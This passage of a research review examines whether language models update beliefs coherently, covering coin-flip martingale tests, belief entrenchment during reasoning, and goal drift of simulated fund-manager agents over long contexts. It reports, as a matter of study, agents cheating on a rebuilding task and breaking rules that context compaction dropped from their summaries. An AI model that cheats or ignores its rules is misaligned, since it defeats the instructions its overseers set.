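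The model's probabilities for strings are still coherent. By the chain rule, its probability of heads on the 52nd flip, judged before the 51st, is that same average of 0.322. The model considers heads more likely on the 52nd flip than on the 51st, which is a mistake only if the coin's bias is fixed. It would make sense if something were gradually bending the coin.

A model can pass the test without updating coherently, so passing proves less than failing. A model that gives the key to the locked chest a 0.72 chance whatever happens has the martingale property. The backwards model, which raises the key's chance from 0.72 to 0.80 after a failure, also passes at that step if it lowers the chance to 0.689 after a success, because 0.72 × 0.689 + 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.72. The test detects predictable drift in forecasts but doesn't detect updates in the wrong direction if they balance out.

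### Continuing a list of coin flips

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied this test to models including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To show why the test matters, the paper describes a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to generate the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates these results, they will change the company's conclusion without adding any evidence.

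In their main experiment, Falck and colleagues gave the model a list of 20, 50 or 100 coin flips and told it that they were independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The model then continued the list 200 times for each setting. If the martingale property holds, heads should be equally common in the first and second halves of the continuations. The researchers also checked whether each generated flip was as closely related to the next flip as to later ones. They compared the results with the range they got by running the same procedure on an exact Bayesian predictor.

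They repeated the test with numbers drawn from a bell curve and with invented patient records. In the records, 30% of patients without a fever and 70% of those with one had a certain disease.

| Data in the prompt | Length of the continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Half as long as the data | Most models pass, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin flips | Twice as long | Failures are more frequent |
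| Coin flips (open models only) | Ten times as long | Larger failures, with a steady drift towards heads |
| 100 numbers with a mean of −1 | Half as long | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly fail |
| Patient records | Half as long | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models tested, both deviate |

Some failure on long continuations is unsurprising. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore give more weight to the short continuations and remove outliers before testing. GPT-3.5's success with the bell curve is less impressive because its continuations varied too little. The prompt stated that the numbers had a variance of 1, so a Bayesian forecast should have a variance above 1, because it also includes uncertainty about the mean. GPT-3.5's continuations had a variance of 0.71.

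The researchers also measured how much the share of heads varied between continuations. A Bayesian predictor becomes more certain of the coin's bias as it sees more flips. If each continuation is half as long as the data, seeing four times as many flips should halve this variation. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, the variation shrank more slowly. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. A strong prior close to the true bias could explain this overconfidence, but it would also have kept the variation small after more flips.

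Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This conclusion holds for Bayesian models of a single fixed coin with reasonably ordinary priors. With 50 flips in the prompt, even quite different priors lead to almost the same test results. But the language model is continuing a text and may not be forecasting a coin, since people who write out lists of "random" flips often make them up. Falck and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between tasks, such as extending a data set and taking part in a conversation. Such a model could conditionalise correctly over a wider list of latent tasks and still fail the test, although its forecasts would be equally unsuitable for the drug company.

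After further training on 10,000 sequences of coin flips, a small version of GPT-3 came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some checks.

### Answering one question a hundred times

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) responds to Falck and colleagues with experiments on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to ordinary use than continuing lists of coin flips. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, saw a question and wrote a list of answers to it, one letter per line. The researchers could read the probability of each letter directly from the network, so they didn't have to estimate the model's forecasts from many continuations.

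On a question about everyday common sense, the average forecast drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The paper presents the violation as largely temporary, like the early steps of a simulation that statisticians discard. It also warns that a stable average doesn't prove that the model has the martingale property. For example, a model that always alternates between A and B, and is equally likely to start with either, has an average forecast for A of 50% at every step, even though each answer completely determines the next.

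The researchers tried two remedies for the early drift. In the first, *answer seeding*, they asked the model the plain question several times in separate conversations and put those answers at the start of the list. Five seeds removed most of the drift. In the second, they fine-tuned the model to move its forecast for an early answer toward its forecast for a later one, which was held fixed. This reduced the drift further, including on two sets of questions not used in the fine-tuning.

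But the beliefs the model settles on are not always good. When Llama-3.1-8B answered common-sense questions directly, it was right 78% of the time. Its long lists of answers gave the right answer only 50% of the time without seeds, 74% with one seed and 78% with five. Greater stability didn't always make the model's confidence more accurate either. On the same questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 without seeds and 0.20 with five, although fine-tuning together with five seeds reduced it to 0.07.

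This doesn't show that the model learns from evidence as Bayes' rule requires, because its own earlier answers contain no new information about the question. The prompt also included an instruction to choose each answer independently of the earlier ones. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the same forecast at every step, which would satisfy the martingale property without any learning. The experiment therefore tests only whether a model's stated uncertainty persists when it guesses repeatedly, which is narrower than what the coin flips tested.

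### Poor priors or poor updates

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested how several small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learn from evidence when researchers supply all the data. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling a model that the coin was biased had little effect unless the model had undergone instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). Models without it mostly continued to give heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever they were told about the coin.

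Actual flips influenced the forecasts much more. Three flips improved them considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's true bias.

In another test, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. A Bayesian who assumed a fixed bias would weigh all the flips equally and finish with a forecast near 0.5. Gupta and colleagues found that a rule that gives older flips less weight matched the models' forecasts better, in some cases almost perfectly. The rule keeps a weight $a$ for heads and a weight $b$ for tails, and forecasts heads with probability $a/(a+b)$. After each flip it multiplies both weights by a discount $\gamma$ and then adds 1 to the weight of whichever side came up. If $\gamma$ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and both weights start at 1, their total never exceeds 10, so the forecast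 depends mostly on the last ten or twenty flips.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' deviations to poor priors rather than poor updates, but their evidence only partly supports this. A poor prior should matter less as flips accumulate, so the errors that remained after 100 flips would require either a very strong prior or a fault in the updating. That fault could be forgetting earlier flips, because a model that relies on a handful of recent flips will never learn a coin's bias precisely. But forgetting is sensible when the coin's bias might change, as it did here.

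Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found similar forgetting with rolls of a loaded die and numbers drawn from a bell curve. The best-fitting discount was below 1 for every model they tested, and lower after instruction tuning. In these sequences too, the source changed after 50 items, so the results don't show how much the models would forget if the source stayed the same. The paper also contradicts itself about the cause. Its introduction reports that update quality is unrelated to the network's attention to earlier items, but its results include a correlation of −0.85 between that attention and the size of the errors.

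A forecaster that forgets in this way has the martingale property exactly, for any value of $\gamma$:

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{\gamma a+1}{\gamma(a+b)+1} + \frac{b}{a+b}\cdot\frac{\gamma a}{\gamma(a+b)+1} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Yet its forecasts aren't exchangeable if $\gamma$ is below 1. If both weights start at 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the forecast probability of heads is 0.486 after heads then tails, but 0.514 after tails then heads. So a model could pass the main test of Falck and colleagues on coin flips and still not be Bayesian about a coin with a fixed bias. Their measure of variation between continuations is better suited to detecting this, because discounting old flips keeps the uncertainty about the bias from shrinking to zero, however many flips there are. Such discounting may explain why the variation shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, though nobody in these studies fitted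 a discount to those two models.

### Evidence before and after a hypothesis

Coin flips test only a small part of what a model knows, so a broader test uses ordinary statements. Suppose someone says they like subtle irony, and a model has to judge whether their favourite author is Jane Austen or Charles Dickens. If the model considers the remark four times as likely from a fan of Austen as from a fan of Dickens, it should multiply its odds on Austen over Dickens by four.

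Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, turned this into the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, which Sobotka and colleagues later applied to games. For each pair of hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and each piece of evidence $x$, the measure uses two quantities:

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

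The coefficient is the correlation between the two, taken over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation. The researchers measured $P(x \mid c_1)$ as the probability of the remark when the author came first, and $P(c_1 \mid x)$ as the probability of the author when the remark came first. The two orderings are different strings, so coherence over strings doesn't guarantee a good score.

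The coefficient was positive for every model and rose with size. It was 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.91.

However, a correlation measures whether larger updates occur where they should, so it can be high even when every update is too small. The reported updates averaged only 30% to 48% of the expected size, measured in log odds. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 46%, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplied them by only about 3.5. Even the largest Qwen model updated in the expected direction only 76% of the time.

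Imran and colleagues rejected a measure based on the size of the errors because a model that assigned the same probability to every token would have no error. Its expected and actual updates would both be zero. The updates they measured were too small, especially for the least probable pieces of evidence, and they don't know why. Since the coefficient doesn't reflect this problem, a model with a higher score is better at ranking pieces of evidence by strength but doesn't necessarily give them the right weight.

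### Beliefs before and after reasoning

The martingale property also applies to an agent that reasons before it answers. Suppose the agent's first impression is that an event is 70% likely. If reasoning then makes it certain, it should settle on "yes" about 70% of the time and "no" about 30%, so that its average final belief is still 70%. If it nearly always becomes more confident of its first impression, its reasoning is biased.

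He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured this by fitting a straight line through many questions:

$$b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{first}} = M\,b_{\text{first}} + \beta_0 + \text{error}.$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. A score of zero means an agent's initial belief doesn't predict the direction of the change. With a score of 0.1, an agent that starts at 0.9 moves upwards by 0.08 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.1. He et al. call a positive score *belief entrenchment*. But a zero score doesn't guarantee that the martingale property holds, because an agent that raised every belief by the same amount would also have a slope of zero.

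One study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. The models either reasoned alone or debated with a copy of themselves. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the text and rated how strongly it supported each claim.

When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the scientific papers and 0.103 for the contested opinions. These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect could build up over a long argument. Asking the models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. In debates about forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero. On forecasting questions,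 settings with scores further from zero tended to have less accurate final predictions, but He and colleagues could not show the same for scientific papers.

How far these scores reflect the models' beliefs depends on the rater. Random errors in rating the first belief would hide entrenchment by pushing the slope down, since a first rating that is too high by chance makes the later change look too low. A systematic error could have the opposite effect. If models start with cautious phrases and end with firm ones, a rater may mistake the change in style for growing confidence. The ratings correlated well with those of two people (0.88 and 0.72), but people may make the same mistake.

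All three negative scores for reasoning alone came when the model was making decisions on scientific papers and the prompt had told it to stick to its initial view. This is hard to explain, because that instruction should have raised the scores.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they used different data and measured beliefs in different ways.

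| Study | What the model conditions on | How the researchers measured beliefs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Supplied data, then its own continuation | Frequencies in the continuations | Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Supplied coin flips | Token probabilities | Open models with up to 12 billion parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Supplied die rolls and numbers | Token probabilities | Gemma-2-2B to Llama-3.1-8B |
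| Imran and colleagues | One supplied statement | Probabilities of phrases | Open models with up to 15 billion parameters |
| He and colleagues | Its own reasoning | Ratings by another model | GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama 4 |
| *From Drift to Coherence* | Its own answers | Token probabilities | Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo models |

When researchers supply the evidence, models usually update in roughly the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Drift and entrenchment are clearest when a model conditions on its own text. The coin-flip failure, which worsened as the continuations grew longer, fits this pattern, as does the tendency of models to treat their own actions and mistakes as evidence. Sobotka and colleagues found that Bayesian agreement declined in Llama 3.1 70B and other models, including in poker and other games where the history contained the models' own moves. An agent's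 history mixes supplied text with text the agent wrote, so neither group of tests alone predicts how coherently the agent will update.

The task also matters. The bell curve was harder than the coin, and Falck and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a coin flip takes one token, while a number such as −1.3 takes several, and the model must get the relationship between those tokens right.

The evidence about model size conflicts even within one family of models, Pythia. Imran and colleagues found that the coefficient rose from 0.51 in a small version to 0.68 in a large one. Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia on coins and found that size made little difference, and that the largest version often did worse than smaller ones. But they measured how far the forecasts were from the correct probabilities, while Imran and colleagues' coefficient is a correlation, which overlooks updates that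 are consistently too small. A larger model may also be better at recognising which author a remark suggests without being better at estimating a frequency.

Instruction tuning also has mixed effects. It made models more responsive to a stated bias, but Zhang and colleagues found that it increased forgetting. In Falck and colleagues' tests, the only instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally performed worst. This comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in other ways too.

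The age of the models limits all of these conclusions. Falck and colleagues reported failures in models from 2023 or earlier, and the coefficient rose with size in models far smaller than those behind current agents. None of the six studies in the table tested a frontier model released in 2026.

### How unfamiliar the tests were

Most of these tests used situations that training almost certainly covered. A particular list of 50 flips is probably new to a model, but the underlying problem, a coin with an unknown bias, appears in many textbooks. Changing the coin's bias halfway through adds a surprise, but that kind of surprise is familiar too. The statements about authors concern common knowledge, and the multiple-choice questions came from public collections that developers may have included in training data.

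Falck and colleagues made the data look stranger by replacing the numbers for heads and tails with random words, such as "tiger" and "hedgehog", and saw no important difference in the models' behaviour. This suggests that the models weren't relying on the usual symbols for coin flips. But the prompt still explained that the data came from a coin, so the models didn't have to discover an unfamiliar rule.

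The forecasting questions come closest to situations not covered in training. He and colleagues chose events whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But questions about elections and prices are a familiar type, and the models reasoned without searching for new evidence. Their entrenchment shows that first impressions can bias reasoning about unknown events, but it does not show how the models would have updated in response to surprising news.

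A direct test would need data generated by a rule unlike anything in training, such as a rule that makes a lock respond to an invented combination of conditions. Researchers could supply observations one at a time and compare each of the model's forecasts with those of Bayesian predictors whose hypotheses include the rule. They would also need a familiar task with the same mathematical structure, to separate the effect of novelty from the effect of a hard calculation.

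## Drift in long contexts

An agent that initially gives the changed world a probability of 0.1 should give it 0.933 after the key has failed three times. A large change in a model's answers over a long session may therefore be a correct response to evidence in the context. The change is *drift* only if that evidence doesn't justify it.

### Telling drift from learning

Added text should change an agent's forecast only if it is relevant to the question. If an agent reads fifty pages about beekeeping between two tries of a key in a lock, its forecast for the second try should be the same as it would have been without them, because the pages contain no evidence about locks.

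A justified change is also one whose direction the agent couldn't have predicted, because of the martingale property. Suppose the agent is about to read a pamphlet by a company that sells hammers. It can expect arguments for using the hammer, so it should change its mind only if they are better or worse than it expected. Over many such pamphlets, these changes should cancel out. An agent that always ends up keener on hammers is drifting. (What matters is the information the agent has. A bystander who knows that the lock has changed can predict that the agent will lose confidence in the key, but the agent can't.)

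Another check is to vary the order of events. If the key has failed twice, the agent's conclusion shouldn't depend on whether the failures came before or after a hundred lines of irrelevant output. Sometimes order should matter, for instance if somebody replaces the lock halfway through or a user withdraws an earlier instruction.

An agent should revise its goals based on instructions, as it revises its beliefs based on evidence. It should change a goal if someone with the authority to change it says to, or if the original instructions called for a change.

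### Beliefs after talking and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested six models. Each model answered a question, carried out a task that filled its context, and then answered the question again. In the talking tasks, two models with opposite views discussed a moral dilemma or a safety question for up to ten rounds. They either debated freely, or one tried to persuade the other with an assigned technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading tasks, which used 51 political survey questions, the model read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, or researched similar material on the web and wrote a report.

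The model had to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement to test its stated beliefs, and act in a way that implied a view to test its behaviour. For example, a model asked about banning single-use plastics might later have to choose between plastic and reusable utensils. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Stated: debate | Stated: reading | Stated: research | Behaviour: debate | Behaviour: reading | Behaviour: research |
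|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 40.6 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 40.0 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.0 | 9.5 | – | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2 | 10.8 | – | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 17.8 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

The paper's headline figures are 54.7% for GPT-5 and 27.2% for Grok 4. GPT-5 changed its stated answer even more often, in 72.7% of cases, when the other model relied on facts and data.

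Some of these changes may be noise, since a model can give different answers when asked the same thing twice. GPT-5's stated political views changed in only 1.7% of cases after research, so noise can't explain most of the 13.5% that changed after reading. But the behaviour of GPT-5, Gemini and Grok changed about as often after research as after reading, so those changes may have had little to do with what the models read. The abstract says that behaviour changed in line with stated beliefs, but the body of the paper describes the two as partly misaligned, which fits the table better.

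The debates are hard to classify as drift because the other model's arguments were relevant to the question, and the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which models disagreed. Bayes' rule still limits how often an agent can expect to change sides. If an agent is 90% confident of its answer, its average final confidence in that answer must also be 90%. Its final confidence is at most 50% when it changes sides and at most 100% when it doesn't, so it can expect to change sides in at most 20% of cases. By the same reasoning, a rate of 54.7% would require an average initial confidence of about 73% or less, and a rate of 72.7% would require 64% or less. The study recorded choices and degrees of agreement, neither of which is a probability, so its data can't show whether GPT-5 was initially that unsure.

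The case for drift is stronger in the reading tasks, because stated beliefs consistently moved towards the politics of the text. But the researchers first measured these beliefs before the model knew what it would read. A model can predict which way a book will argue from a title like *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, so the measured shift may include a response to the title alone. A cleaner test would measure stated beliefs after the model has seen the title and again after it has read the book.

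Geng and colleagues also tested whether relevant sentences caused the shift. With three conservative texts and ten topics, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, whether or not the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic. With progressive texts, blanking them out reduced the figure from 70% to 53%. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information. Yet the ten most relevant sentences of the conservative texts changed 77% of Grok's answers on their own, so specific information also seems to be enough. A political book also still reveals its author's outlook after 200 of its sentences are removed.

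*BeliefShift* (2026) proposes a benchmark with a track that tests whether a model can distinguish updates based on evidence from drift under conversational pressure.

### Goals during a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal and measured how well they kept to it. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt (the standing instructions) told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. Every quarter the agent received prices and news, some of it designed to push it towards the other goal. For example, an emission-minimising agent might receive an email from a pension fund that needed higher returns. The drift score is the fall in the share of money the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure.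 A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

With a short prompt stating the goal, profit-maximising agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and emission-minimising agents between 0.25 and 0.37. A longer prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and to ignore the alternative completely, reduced drift significantly in every model. None of the emails told the agent to change its goal, but a stakeholder's email is some evidence of what the fund wants, and the short prompt left room for doubt about that. Some of the drift under the short prompt may therefore have been reasonable inference, but this is much harder to argue for the longer prompt.

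In a harder version, which resembled the plan "key, key, hammer", the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched reliably even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, with only slight delays in selling. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents generally drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought. This drift is a failure of dynamic consistency, since the switch was part of the plan from the start.

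In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, every newer model kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters, apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted over the previous 30 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued to drift and generally made the portfolio worse. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini transcript, so the results may partly reflect peculiarities of that run.

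When the models were given a GPT-4o mini transcript with 32 quarters of cutting emissions before a switch to profits, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right portfolio within ten quarters. The other models usually put new money into profitable stocks but kept the stocks they already held. The prompt included an explicit instruction to use the whole budget, including stocks already held, so these models seem more likely to have overlooked an instruction than to have adopted another goal.

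The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to treat the most serious cases first. Of the models that took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3 still showed notable drift in the pressure test. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading stocks, but the simulations also differed in length and in the values at stake.

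### Inferring who is writing

One explanation for these shifts is that the model is correctly inferring what sort of writer or task produced its context. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a formula. They showed small models up to 128 questions of the form "is this something you would say?", each with the answer that a certain character would give. Some of the characters were psychopathic or narcissistic. The models' answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. With $N$ examples in the context, the formula for the log odds that the model answers in character is

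$$\log \frac{P(\text{character} \mid N)}{P(\text{default} \mid N)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how much less each further example counts. The character takes over when the right-hand side reaches zero, at $N^* = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$.

Suppose the prior odds against the character are 1,000 to 1, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5 (all invented for illustration). Then $b$ is −6.9, and the character's probability rises from 8% after 20 examples to 51% after 48, the crossover point, and 89% after 80. A sudden change in behaviour late in a session can therefore come from evidence that has accumulated steadily since the beginning.

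For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The predictions were for cases left out of the fitting, but these involved the same characters and differed only in how strongly the researchers had altered the network's internal activity, which acts like a change in the prior. The updating also isn't exactly Bayesian for independent examples, which would require $\alpha$ to be zero. A Bayesian who thought the examples partly repeated one another would also discount later ones, but Bigelow and colleagues instead chose the discount to match a pattern found in earlier experiments.

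On this account, an agent that takes over GPT-4o mini's transcript has read 30 quarters of evidence that the fund manager in this text gives in to emails. A model that reads a long conservative book may likewise infer that the text that follows should share its outlook. Geng and colleagues perhaps encouraged this inference by asking for a summary that would "fully capture the spirit of the document". Such a model could conditionalise correctly over latent tasks while its views on propositions still drift, because who wrote the preceding text is no evidence about whether a ban on plastics is wise.

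### Copying and competing statements

A simpler explanation is that models copy the pattern of the earlier text. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agent had written in the first phase of the harder task with random strings. Although such text makes no sense for a fund manager, drift increased with the number of these examples, and models that had drifted more in the original task tended to drift more in this test. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

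Copying and inference are hard to separate, since a model that infers "this writer produces gibberish" will also produce gibberish. They should lead to different behaviour when the context explains the earlier actions. Given a note that the previous manager was dismissed for disobeying instructions, a model that infers the task should stop following that manager's example, while one that copies should continue. Inference should also extend to behaviour that the transcript never showed. An agent's own actions can have the same effect as an inherited transcript, much as in self-delusion. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, though the reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

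The remaining possibility is that the agent fails to find or weigh its original instructions because they are so far back in the context. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance alone does not explain the drift.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports a similar result in a value-lookup task. The researchers kept the context length fixed and filled the context with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the correct one. With the similar statements, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. A single statement that gave the same item a different value multiplied the loss on the correct answer by a factor of 9 to 110. The network's attention to the correct statement predicted the loss. This would explain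 why a repeated token did little harm in the fund experiment, while a long record of pursuing another goal did a great deal. It also suggests that copying and failed retrieval both result from competition for attention.

In more realistic tests, long contexts still cause trouble, perhaps because they usually contain more competing material. Several studies from 2026 measure the decline:

- *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on contexts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Most declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, but some then dropped sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000. Reasoning models lost proportionally less.
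- *LEAPS* (2026) found that simple recall stayed fairly steady from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while the ability to track a series of changes declined steadily. Learning a pattern from examples improved at first, as models used the extra data, and then got worse.
- *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median fall of 10.4 points in accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most models also invented more answers about things that the documents did not mention.

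The results on tracking changes matter most for an agent that has to update. The agent may be able to quote any one observation and still lose track of what a hundred of them together imply.

*General Decision Models* (2026) directly tests the effect of order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a specialised decision model, answered questions that depended on one supporting sentence. All three did worst when that sentence was near the middle of the context. The sentence's position among irrelevant text is not evidence about the answer, so this dependence is a fault, even though it may not push the model's beliefs in any particular direction.

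### Histories that have been summarised

Compaction avoids very long contexts but can remove evidence from the history altogether. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the program may still keep a full record in storage.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how compaction affects agents' performance. On long research and programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored nearly the same whether compaction happened after 160,000 tokens or 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on one of the three benchmarks, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

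Agents maintained their performance better than they retained their rules. In one benchmark, an agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: it could not copy the original, use the internet or submit unoriginal work. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the model had explicit instructions to keep constraints when summarizing. Each summary drew on the one before, so a rule that was left out rarely reappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

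Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints that users had set in real programming sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because the agent needs the requirements to continue. It can also often recover them from its files, whereas the other instructions may exist only in the conversation.

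In the rebuilding task, agents started cheating before the first compaction, so they can't have started because compaction removed a rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows more directly that losing a rule can change behaviour. Across seven models, agents never broke a rule that was in their context, but broke it in 30% of cases after compaction. None of those violations occurred in cases where a judging model found that the rule had survived compaction.

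An agent that breaks a rule missing from its summary may still be updating correctly on the history it has left. The mistake was in the summary, which the model usually wrote itself. Training can address this by making compaction part of reinforcement learning, as in *CompactionRL* (2026), so that the agent practises both writing summaries and continuing from them. Training then covers summarised histories too. Salle and colleagues suggest that more practice of this kind might be why newer models cope better than GPT-5.3-Codex, though they can't rule out that the newer models write better summaries.

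### Predictions for novel states

If drift comes from inferring a character or task, it should happen sooner in novel situations that weaken the model's default behaviour. In the example above, the odds were 1,000 to 1 against the new character, and it took over after 48 examples. If a strange environment weakened the default so much that the odds were only 10 to 1, six examples would be enough. The change should also follow a pattern from training, because the model can infer only characters and tasks to which it gives some prior probability.

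If agents copy earlier actions, their success depends on whether the right action matches those already in the history. An agent could get through a hundred new rooms where the key opens every chest, then fail at the first chest that needs a hammer. The fund experiments fit this explanation, since agents had more trouble switching goals than keeping one under pressure.

When an agent fails to retrieve or preserve evidence, it should make the most errors about facts it discovered during the task. A programming agent that loses track of how a popular library works can usually recover the answer from its weights, but if it forgets that the project has removed one of the library's functions, its weights will lead it to assume the function is still there. A history much longer than those in training is also a situation that training didn't cover, and the small transformers trained on short sequences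 became less accurate on longer ones.

None of these studies varied novelty while keeping everything else the same. Menon and colleagues built the emergency-room simulation for their study, whereas the stock-trading one was already public. Yet inherited drift was weaker in the emergency room, so novelty can't be the only thing that determines how much an agent drifts.

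## When the same question is worded differently

After the key has failed twice, an agent's history might contain the words "the key failed twice" or the log entry "key: 2 attempts, 0 successes". Both give the same evidence about the lock, so a coherent agent should give the changed world a probability of 0.735 after reading either one. In general, a coherent agent gives a proposition the same probability after any two prompts that carry the same evidence about it, but the chain rule doesn't enforce this. Dragonevskiy calls this requirement the "law of one price", and his example of two authors with different styles broke it. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) states the ideal for whole questions, which is that a perfect world model would behave identically on logically equivalent phrasings.

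### When wording is evidence

The best defence of a model that breaks this rule is that the wording is itself evidence. Suppose people whose lock has changed ask "Has someone replaced the lock?" 60% of the time, and people whose lock hasn't changed ask it 30% of the time. Hearing that question should double the odds that the lock has changed. But if a researcher chooses the wording by tossing a coin, the question is equally likely whether or not the lock has changed, so the odds should stay the same. A model that isn't told about the coin may reasonably treat the wording as a person's choice, so some failures in tests are excusable.

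The defence works less well for the order of options. Quiz writers may put the right answer in some positions more often than others, so a model predicting quizzes can reasonably favour those positions. It no longer has this reason when it is told that a program shuffled the options. The defence also doesn't cover the preference for the letter A that Sobotka and colleagues found, because the prompt included the payoffs and the letter didn't affect them.

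Careless formatting may be a sign of a careless writer, so it gives an agent good reason to expect more mistakes in the text that follows, but no reason to change its beliefs about a lock. The choice between logically equivalent questions, such as "Has the lock changed?" and "Is the lock the same as ever?", may reveal what the asker suspects. Once the agent has heard both in one conversation, it has both hints, so its two answers should be consistent.

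Even when a question's wording carries information, it has to affect related answers consistently. If a user's optimism leads an agent to raise its probability that a share price will rise, the agent must lower its probability that the price won't rise by the same amount.

### Order, formatting and paraphrase

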